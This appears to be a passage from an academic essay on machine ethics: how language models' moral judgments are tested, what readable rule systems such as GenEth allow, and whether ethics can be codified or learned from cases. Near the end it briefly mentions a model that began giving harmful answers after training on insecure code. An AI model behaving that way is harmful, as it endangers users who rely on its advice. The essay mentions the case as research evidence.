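*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares predicting people's ethical judgments to predicting their answers to mathematical questions. A program could predict those answers perfectly without being any good at mathematics, because it would reproduce people's mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

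A better test changes one detail that matters and checks whether the verdict changes with it. Guarini used contrast cases of this kind to study how people revise their judgments. One of GenEth's new driving questions similarly repeats the hay-bale case without the vehicle close behind. A *contrast set* applies the idea on a larger scale, with many small edits to a model's test cases.

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, made one for Moral Stories, a collection of short stories in which somebody either follows or breaks a social norm. The model was a single classifier based on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. Given each story and its consequences, it classified the action as moral or not.

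| Change to the story | Number tested | Should the verdict change? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | | 99.6% |
| Names or genders swapped | 324 | No | 100% |
| A different norm attached | 333 | No | 98% |
| Words added that call the action moral or immoral | 227 | No | 77% |
| Wording that hints at a verdict | 101 | No | 59% |
| A detail of the story altered | 188 | Yes | 52% |

In one altered story, a child gives classmates candy cigarettes instead of real ones. Such edits could be as short as three to five words. Accuracy was 26% when only the object changed, as here, but there were only 23 such stories.

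A classifier that judged the original stories correctly and overlooked every edit would score close to zero, so 52% here means that this one noticed about half the edits, not that it was guessing. It seems to have learned something about what makes the actions wrong, along with a good deal about which words usually appear in stories of wrongdoing. One person wrote both the edits and the new verdicts, so some of the "errors" may be debatable.

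Current models are unlikely to be fooled by candy cigarettes, but they still sometimes change their verdicts when nothing important has changed. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests four models on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Adding a trivial detail, such as that a conversation took place over breakfast, reversed 6.9% of verdicts. Replacing the forum's usual question with "Am I at fault" reversed 21.3%.

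Other edits in that study are harder to interpret. Adding that most people think the writer overreacted reversed 11.6% of verdicts, but other people's opinions are some evidence about what happened. Another edit removed the writer's statement that they felt bad for blowing up, and remorse may matter morally. The breakfast edit is the clearest test, and the models did fairly well on it.

### Marking the reasoning

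If a model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, it makes sense to assess the reasons too. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate language models' moral competence, and only 39% of them assess the quality of the reasoning. All but one have models give verdicts, and 75% compare the answers with a reference standard. Three test whether a model can tell that it needs more information.

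Snoswell and colleagues mainly object that nearly all these tests use short stories already stripped of irrelevant details. They say this does 99% of the work for the model and tests it only on the last 1%. The figure is rhetorical, but the objection also applies to MedEthEx, because its user supplies the duty levels.

Kilov and colleagues tried to measure the missing part. They gave people and six language models the same five tasks for each story:

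1. Identify the morally relevant features.
2. Say how important each one is.
3. Explain why it matters.
4. Reach an overall judgment.
5. Say what further information would help.

The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, all of them now old. Members of the public then chose the better response from each pair on each task.

In the first experiment, which used 12 stories from published sources, no model did significantly worse than lay people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. For the task of identifying features, assessors would prefer GPT-4o's answer to the lay answer an estimated 58% or so of the time. The human baseline was strong because the researchers had picked the best of several lay responses to each story.

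The second experiment used 12 unpublished stories with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. Three models now did significantly worse than lay people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with an expected preference rate of about 41%, down from 53% in the first experiment. No model differed significantly from lay people in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion. Assessors also didn't rate the professional philosophers who took part significantly above lay people on any task.

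The philosophers' result may mean that moral expertise makes little difference, or that the assessors couldn't recognise it. The assessors didn't agree much. In the second experiment, an average of 73% chose the more popular response in each comparison. With about nine people judging each comparison, coin tosses would have produced an average of about 64%. Kilov and colleagues also warn that differences in style may have affected the choices.

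The reversal between the two experiments has not held up well. Lazar (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, calls the 12-case data set too small and describes a follow-up with 1,000 cases. The researchers added irrelevant details, surrounding chat transcripts and other distractions, and compared the features that models identified with and without them. Capable models identified largely the same features either way, but a very small model was thrown off completely. This is good evidence that noise no longer distracts the best models much, at least in text. It is weaker evidence that they pick the right features, because a model could overlook the same thing in both versions.

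### Twenty-three thousand criteria

Pairwise comparisons show only which response people prefer. *MoReBench* (2025) instead gives each of 1,000 dilemmas a marking scheme. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the criteria, 23,018 in total. A criterion might cover whether the response identifies a particular person's interests, explains how two considerations interact or avoids harmful advice. Each has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model decides which criteria a response meets.

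The marking does not depend on which action the response recommends. As a check, two groups of experts wrote high-quality analyses of the same 30 dilemmas, arguing for opposite conclusions. Their average scores (0.53 and 0.55) did not differ significantly. A test can therefore reward good reasoning on both sides of a question, which the Ethical Turing Test could not do.

Experts who were trying to write well scored far below 1, the score for a perfect response, so a model that misses many of the criteria is not necessarily reasoning badly. This matters because *MoReBench* draws a fairly pessimistic conclusion about models.

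In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that much of the shortfall comes from the marking schemes. The models' essays were marked against lists of criteria written by experts, but an essay rarely includes every relevant point its writer could list. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas. Lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of the experts' criteria, while the same models' essays had scored 68% to 72%.

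They also found that 44% of the experts' criteria broke *MoReBench*'s rule that a criterion should reflect what most good responses would include. Some required two things at once or a particular way of making a point. GPT-5.4 proposed new wording for these, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Zhu and Lazar make a good case that the original scores were too low, but the new ones may be too high. On the revised criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, while GPT-5.4 scored 89.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Either small models are nearly as good as large ones at moral reasoning, or the revised criteria are too general to show the difference. Zhu and Lazar accept that the method doesn't test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations before it, a step Ross left to perception.

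A model may also imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) calls the *facsimile problem*. A list of sensible considerations is easy to imitate because many people have written similar ones. None of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey checked whether a model's stated reasons had produced its verdict.

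Imitation is harder when a test checks whether many judgments fit together. Lazar describes an experiment with 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement in which something that matters steadily increases. A ladder might, for example, start with saving one life, then ten, then a hundred. The model repeatedly chooses between each version and an unrelated statement. If its preferences are coherent, it should choose saving a hundred lives over the unrelated statement at least as often as it chooses saving ten. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, while a model without the later training that makes it an assistant scored 10%.

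### What a readable rule allows

GenEth would pass that test automatically, because under its rules satisfying a duty more fully never makes an action worse. Readers can confirm this from the format of the rules without running any cases, whereas they cannot establish a similar property of a language model by reading its weights.

A readable rule over a few features also makes it possible to check every case. MedEthEx's dilemma has 18 cases, so an ethicist could review the program's verdict on every combination of harm, benefit and autonomy in an afternoon. The ethicist would still have to worry about patients whose situations these features don't adequately describe.

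The same check applies to GenEth's driving principle, which contradicts itself when a driver swerves to avoid a pedestrian. With the autonomy differential fixed, the other four differentials can take 9 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 3,645 combinations of values. Applying the five published clauses to each combination (a calculation that is not in the Andersons' paper) shows that the principle recommends exactly one action in 1,070 of them and both actions in the other 2,575, or 71%.

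Many of those combinations may never occur on a road, so 71% is not an estimate of how often a car would run into this problem. But the swerving driver is clearly not an isolated case. The Ethical Turing Test had eight questions about driving, six of which were training cases, and the problem does not show up in the reported results. A program could have found it in less than a second, without consulting an ethicist.

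Checking every case depends more on having few possible inputs than on having a readable rule. Someone could run Guarini's network on all 65,536 combinations of its phrases, but they would then have to read 65,536 verdicts. A readable rule makes the review much shorter, because a person can read the clause "any advantage in preventing harm is enough" once and object to everything it implies. No one could list every case for a model that accepts ordinary sentences.

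Researchers can look inside a network, but they need to test what they find. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines components in 14 models that seem to deal with morality. Such a component might only be responding to a cue word, so the comparison sentences include ones about etiquette, prudence, beauty and belief that also end with "is morally". The study warns that its estimates are inflated on the sentences used to find the components, so it tests the components on new ones. GenEth's score on its own training cases calls for the same caution, although it is at least clear what GenEth's clause about speeding refers to.

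### Who marks the test?

Checking for contradictions can show that a principle is faulty, but a consistent principle, such as "Always accept the refusal", can still be wrong. To find out whether it is right, someone has to compare it with verdicts they trust, and those come from the same kinds of people who supplied the training verdicts.

When a program's answer differs from an ethicist's, either could be wrong, but the Ethical Turing Test always counts the difference against the program. A program would therefore score lower for avoiding an error common among ethicists. This is awkward for the Andersons, who hope machines might behave better than people usually do.

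Marking the reasoning doesn't remove the difficulty, because somebody has to decide which considerations a good response should mention. Zhu and Lazar disagreed with nearly half of the experts' criteria as written, and used language models to revise the criteria and mark the results. Snoswell and colleagues would ask whether a model is reasonable instead of looking for one correct verdict per case. The model's verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should support them with adequate reasons and treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. That seems right for questions on which thoughtful people differ, but someone still has to decide where the acceptable range ends.

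The circularity does less damage if the people who write the test are independent of those who wrote the program. Ethicists who had no part in the training can at least expose one person's peculiar views, as the four outsiders did for GenEth. Asking the ethicists twice would also help, since people often change their verdicts on hard cases. Relying on judgments that are easier to make than the verdicts helps too. For example, people may disagree about who was at fault in a family quarrel but be certain that the answer doesn't depend on whether the quarrel happened over breakfast.

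None of this settles a disagreement about the foundations of ethics. Lucas and Comstock's utilitarian program, HedonMed, sometimes overrides a fully autonomous refusal and MedEthEx never does, so HedonMed would lose marks on a test written by the Andersons' ethicist, and MedEthEx would lose marks on one written by Lucas and Comstock.

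## Does learnability from cases show that ethics can be codified?

People learn to use words like "wrong" and "unfair" from a limited number of examples, and then apply them to new situations. Some philosophers conclude that morality must follow a pattern that could in principle be written down. Others believe that morality cannot be written down, and conclude that no machine can learn it. Whether either inference holds depends on what counts as writing morality down.

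### From learning to a pattern

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, give an example of a verdict that changes twice. We learn that an action broke a promise and judge it wrong. Then we learn that breaking the promise was the only way to save a life, and judge it right. Finally, we learn that many more people died as a result, and judge it wrong again. We could state each of these facts without moral words.

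The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their argument in four premises, in which "natural" properties are those that people can describe without moral terms:

1. Worlds that are identical in every natural respect are identical in every moral respect.
2. If so, there is a true statement of the form "any action that is N is right", where N lists all the natural ways for an action to be right.
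3. The items on this list have something in common.
4. A true statement of this form, whose items have something in common, is a moral principle without exceptions (a total standard).

It follows that there are true total standards.

Hardly anyone disputes that if two doctors do exactly the same thing for the same reasons in exactly the same circumstances, it can't be right for one and wrong for the other. But this yields only an enormous list of cases and verdicts, including irrelevant details such as the colour of the patient's socks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, generalists and particularists mostly agree that such a list would not be a principle, partly because it wouldn't explain anything.

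The argument depends on the claim that right actions have something in common. Jackson and colleagues reason that there may be infinitely many right actions, so nobody could learn the word "right" by meeting every one. Since people do learn it, they must have picked up on something that right actions share. Dancy gives another version of the generalist's thought in his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which is that if the ability to tell right from wrong is not "a matter of magic", it must rest on at least implicit knowledge of regularities.

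Pointing to holism doesn't answer this argument, since a pattern can include features that change direction. Jackson and colleagues are prepared to accept holism.

### Penguins, tact and the word "and"

Dancy denies that learners need a common element. He appeals to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory that people learn a word by picking up what is typical of the things it applies to. Birds typically fly and have feathers, but penguins don't fly and some chicks have no feathers. We still call them birds because they have enough of the typical properties. People might likewise learn what right actions are typically like, and count an unusual action as right if it is similar enough to those.

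This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that all right actions must share a feature, but actions can fit a pattern without sharing one. A simple morality might count an action as right if at least two of these things are true: it keeps a promise, it hurts nobody, and everyone affected agrees to it. Three right actions could each lack a different one of these features, so no feature would belong to all three. "At least two out of three" would still be an exact and very short total standard. Dancy therefore needs the stronger claim that no rule settles which features are typical or how many are enough.

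Dancy also compares moral concepts to the word "and". English speakers understand "two and two make four", "the smoke rose higher and higher" and "And what do you think you are doing?", although he thinks these uses need not share a core meaning. Speakers have learned a range of contributions the word can make, and can cope with new ones. He thinks someone who understands cruelty has similarly learned a range of differences that cruelty can make to what one should do.

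Language models make this comparison less helpful to him, because they are finite programs that use "and" in all these ways. So even if the word has no core meaning, a finite set of instructions can produce competent use of it, although no grammar book contains those instructions.

Dancy thinks the hardest objection to particularism about rationality is the one about learning from experience. Suppose a teenager who has always dismissed tact comes to see why it mattered on one occasion, and applies the lesson afterwards. A generalist can say that the teenager extracted a principle. Dancy says that the teenager learned what to look out for and how tact can matter, which informs later judgments without determining them. This plausibly describes how learning feels, but looking out for tact is useful only if tact tends to matter in new situations too, which is already a regularity of some kind.

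### A similarity that outsiders cannot see

McDowell's work suggests another reply. Cruel acts have cruelty in common, but there may be no way to pick out the same group without the concept of cruelty, an idea philosophers call *shapelessness*. Mocking a stammer, hiding a letter and staying silent at the wrong moment can all be cruel. An outsider who had only physical descriptions of these acts might never work out which other acts belonged with them.

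Jackson and colleagues object that a word must apply to things because of how those things are. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) discusses this platitude in a limited defence of shapeless particularism. A follower of McDowell could accept the platitude and reply that being cruel is one of the ways an act can be.

In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the claim that moral terms are shapeless. The weak version is that the meaning of "cruel" doesn't include a non-moral description of cruel acts. Someone who knew which acts were cruel could still discover what they had in common and write it down in non-moral terms. The strong version denies that there is any such similarity to discover. Väyrynen has found no positive argument for the strong version. The boldest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is that moral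 terms may be shapeless for all we know. Moral terms would not be shapeless just because the pattern was too complicated to put into words. Non-moral terms such as "pain" and "belief" may be shapeless too.

Suppose a language model could call new acts cruel in just the cases where competent people would. Its calculations might track a non-moral similarity among cruel acts, in which case the strong version of shapelessness is false. Or the model might have acquired the concept of cruelty from people's use of the word. Either would be good news for machine ethics. A defender of shapelessness could still say that the calculations are too disorderly to reflect a real similarity, but it would be strange for disorderly calculations to keep giving the right answers in new cases. Current models can't fully do this, because they agree with people mostly where people agree with one another.

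MedEthEx and GenEth are compatible with shapelessness, since their features are already moral or close to it. An exact rule can map harm and respect for autonomy to a verdict even if no non-moral description covers all and only the autonomous refusals.

### A pattern, a program and a rulebook

"Ethics can be codified" could mean that right actions follow a pattern, that a finite text could capture the pattern, or that people could use the text.

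How much pattern ethics must contain depends on how well people judge new cases. The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a person of practical wisdom could not reliably reach the right verdict across a full range of new circumstances unless a finite number of considerations could serve as reasons, with a finite number of enablers and defeaters affecting them in regular ways. Critics cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reply that this assumes too much wisdom, or that moral wisdom is a wide-ranging skill that can fail in utterly new circumstances. The critics seem right about actual people. When ventilators first kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had stopped working, experienced doctors had no settled view of what to do. So human learning is evidence of a substantial pattern, but not of one that covers every case.

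Ten yes-or-no features allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign one of two verdicts to each combination. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ of these have a description shorter than 100 binary digits, because there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ such descriptions. Almost all the others are jumbles that nobody could state much more briefly than by listing every verdict. Someone who had seen 50 verdicts from a typical jumble could only guess at the other 974. If people predict unseen verdicts much better than by guessing, the verdicts can probably be stated much more briefly than by listing them all.

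However, part of the pattern may come from the learner. "Take this learner, show it these 50 cases and write down its verdicts on the rest" is also a finite description of the pattern. That description is short if the learner is a short program, but if the learner is a person, it has to include the person, along with all the reactions that McDowell thinks people share. Jackson and colleagues are right that successful learning requires a pattern, but McDowell may be right that nobody could state it briefly without relying on a reader who already has human reactions.

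A trained network can be written out as a finite text, but that text can be far from usable. Even in Guarini's small Moral Case Classifier, each phrase requires 768 multiplications if every context unit connects to every hidden unit, as is usual in such networks. "Jill kills Jack in self-defence" has four phrases and so requires about 3,100 multiplications. A clerk with a calculator who took ten seconds over each one would finish in about nine hours. The clerk would make no moral judgment along the way and would not know why the verdict was "permissible". Using each of Delphi's 11 billion numbers just once, at one per second, would take about 350 years.

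The weights of such a network are technically a finite set of rules that someone could apply without further moral judgment. A network that gave the right verdict in every case would therefore show that ethics can be codified in this sense, but no network has come close to doing so. McDowell's view implies only that any code will go wrong somewhere, so a high test score is compatible with it.

The philosopher Paul Churchland has long held that moral knowledge is more like a neural network's weights than a rulebook. He thinks it consists of skills that the brain learns from experience, sorting situations by how close they are to learned prototypes. The rules people state are only a crude summary of those skills, which would explain why someone can know many moral rules and still treat people badly without noticing. Andy Clark, a philosopher who shares much of this view, objects that stated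 rules do more than summarise, because people use them to direct one another's attention and solve problems together. Guarini's difficulty with reclassification supports Clark's objection. If Churchland is right, a complete description of the connections in a person's brain would codify that person's morality, including its mistakes, but nobody could use it.

### If ethics cannot be codified, can a machine learn it?

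Whatever a computer learns is a finite program. If saying that ethics can't be codified means that no finite program gives the right verdict in every case, then no computer can learn all of ethics, although one could still do as well as most people. But if it means only that people could never write a usable rulebook, a computer might still be able to learn ethics.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that autonomous weapons cannot replicate human moral judgment, because no list of rules can capture it. They think judgment requires something else, such as moral imagination, the ability to perceive a fact as a moral consideration, or the ability to reach a wide reflective equilibrium. This is a strong objection to a weapon that follows a list of rules. It applies to a trained network only if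 no finite program could do what these abilities do, and that doesn't follow from the failure of lists.

Purves and colleagues have a second objection, which would apply even if the machine's decisions were perfect. They imagine a racist who joins a just war so that he can kill people of an ethnicity he hates. Even if he kills only enemy soldiers, he does it for the wrong reasons, and they argue that a machine could never act for the right ones. This may be a good reason to keep machines from deciding whom to kill. It is a weaker objection to a robot that hands out medicine, and it doesn't show that a machine couldn't learn which decisions are right.

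Aristotle thought a good person needs practical wisdom to see what a situation calls for. In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Ruth Groff and John Symons contrast this rational power with machine learning's reliance on regularities. But Aristotle also thought that people need experience to become wise. It is hard to see how experience could help if the right response to a new situation had no regular connection to anything in earlier ones.

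### The robot and the gluten-free bread

Graff makes a more modest objection, which is harder to answer. A network might in principle do the right thing at least as often as a good person, but we could not reliably predict that it would.

We judge people's moral competence by their record, but also by the reasons they give and how they give them. Someone who explains a broken promise in an offhand way may not have grasped what they did, even if the excuse is good. Graff argues that such signs are informative because people share a biology and an upbringing, which are part of what Wittgenstein called a form of life. A network shares neither, so we can judge it only by its record. Any finite record is consistent with many ways of continuing it, as Wittgenstein's pupil and Goodman's "grue" illustrate. This is a practical worry, since a change too small for people to notice can make an accurate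 image classifier label a panda a gibbon.

Graff imagines a care robot whose patient must avoid gluten but sometimes forgets. The robot learns from examples to step in when the patient orders bread. A person would understand that the point is to prevent harm from gluten, but the robot may have learned only to react to things shaped like bread. If gluten-free bread then came on the market, the robot would stop the patient from buying it, for no good reason.

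More training cases would help, but Graff gives two reasons why they may help less in ethics than in recognising pictures. A picture contains everything the classifier needs, whereas a moral situation can depend on tone of voice or shared memories, which are hard to put into a training case. Society also keeps changing, so new cases are more likely to fall outside the range of the old ones.

Correcting the robot has the same problem. When we correct a person, we can ask them to imagine being in someone else's position, and their response gives us some idea of whether they understood. With a network, Graff says, we can only add more cases and retrain it, without knowing whether it understood.

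A hybrid system, such as DelphiHYBRID, combines learning with written rules. Graff thinks that if the rules can overrule what the system has learned, they will sometimes be wrong in the way McDowell described, and that if the learned part can overrule the rules, the system still depends on a network that may have generalised badly. This seems a weak objection to using hybrids, because two imperfect methods can catch some of each other's mistakes, as DelphiHYBRID's rules did on trick questions. But Graff is right that a hybrid doesn't remove either source of error.

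### Learning from people and from their writing

People also generalise from few cases, and children learn morality without being given a labelled set of dilemmas. The philosopher Peter Railton argues that moral learning can grow out of general learning abilities. Infants pick up statistical patterns in speech before anyone teaches them grammar, and children can similarly learn what other people want and what hurts them. If general abilities are enough for children, a machine may not need a special moral faculty either.

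Graff could accept all of this. Humans share an inductive bias, so the way one person generalizes from examples to new cases rarely strikes others as bizarre. The question is whether training can give a machine a similar bias.

Language models are the best candidates, because human writing records much of our form of life, including apologies, rebukes, excuses and jokes, and people's reactions to them. Graff describes networks that learn from bare labels such as "this act is wrong", but a language model also learns from explanations. We can ask it to imagine someone else's position, and a current model can explain what gluten-free bread is for. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) cites an experiment in which people rated advice from GPT-4o as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column.

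These ratings measure how good the advice seemed, and using conversation to check a model's understanding has the same weakness. When a person says "I see your point" after a correction, we have some reason to expect better behaviour. A model has read that phrase many times and can produce it whether or not its behaviour will improve. The model that started giving harmful answers after training on insecure code also illustrates Graff's worry better than the bread example does, because it had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. So learning from text answers much of Graff's argument that machines lack the background to learn from moral examples, but less of the argument that we can't tell what they have learned.

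### Can the rest of ethics fill the gaps?

No training set covers everything, so a learner has to work out the missing parts from the rest. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that true things form a connected web into which lies don't fit. If so, a model could use those connections to fill gaps and correct mistakes in its data. Queloz argues that this may work for geography but not for ethics.

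To show how truths can support one another, Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A grid with three rows and three columns contains a single X. We know that the X is not in the first row, the third row, or the square where the second row meets the third column. From this we can work out that it is not in the third column at all, because it must be in the second row, and that row's only square in the third column is ruled out.

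According to *value pluralism*, ethics is less connected than this, because there are many distinct values that often conflict, and no common scale or fixed order of priority settles the conflicts. Honesty may require telling a friend the truth while kindness requires keeping quiet. When two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one must be false, but pluralists think that conflicting moral claims can both be true. The claim we don't act on still leaves us with regret or a duty to make amends, much like Ross's broken promise. If so, a learner that discards conflicting values to make its data consistent would distort what it is trying to learn.

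A system called Kaleido is designed to preserve conflicts between values. Its training data includes 31,000 situations that people described, drawn from Delphi's public website, and about 218,000 values, rights and duties that GPT-4 attached to them. Given a lie that protects a friend's feelings, Kaleido can list both honesty and the friend's well-being. It also gives each value a relevance score, but Queloz points out that this score mainly reflects how likely GPT-4 was to mention the value, rather than how important the value is.

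Queloz's argument depends on value pluralism, which utilitarians reject. Even if pluralism is true, verdicts within a single dilemma can support one another well. The commonsense inference that settled most of MedEthEx's unseen cases doesn't require a common scale, so a pluralist can accept it. Extending verdicts to a different dilemma is harder, because knowing how to weigh harm against autonomy in a hospital is little help in weighing loyalty against honesty between friends.

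Pluralism is also a problem for GenEth's use of contradictions to find missing features. If two options are equally defensible in different ways, an ethicist might choose one today and the other tomorrow without making a mistake either time. The two choices would still count as a contradiction, and the ethicist would look for a missing feature that doesn't exist.

Queloz adds that when values conflict, people have to judge for themselves what matters most. Someone choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting would still have to decide even if a machine gave them a perfect list of considerations. This is a good reason for an adviser to leave some questions open, but it is less useful for a robot that has to act before anyone can answer them.

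### Where a code may be enough

Machines can be useful without learning the whole of ethics. Graff thinks they may be acceptable in domains where people can list nearly everything that might matter and state, without exceptions, how each thing matters. Such domains are more likely to be public, since officials are supposed to treat people impartially and usually don't know them personally. They should also be domains where we don't want individual discretion. Disaster triage, deciding whom to treat first when there are too many casualties, is a plausible example. Most countries already use checklists or decision trees for it.

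The Dutch childcare benefit scandal shows why it isn't enough for rules to be public. Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, often because of innocent administrative errors. Several politicians and journalists partly blamed a reliance on general checklists and algorithms, which left officials too little freedom to look at individual cases. It is hard to write a rule that distinguishes honest mistakes from fraud.

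Graff would allow written rules or hybrids in suitable domains, but thinks systems that only learn from examples remain a problem even there, because they may generalise badly. This worry is much weaker when someone can check every case, as with MedEthEx. But the description of a case can still omit something important, such as the newborn who might catch an infection, so Graff's requirement to list nearly everything that matters is the harder one to meet.

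Graff's tests and the Andersons' rule that machines should act only where ethicists agree also favour different domains. Triage suits Graff's tests because we want it to be impersonal, but ethicists disagree about who should be treated first. Refusals of treatment may fit the Andersons' rule better, at least in the clearer cases, but most patients would probably want a doctor to use some discretion in handling them.
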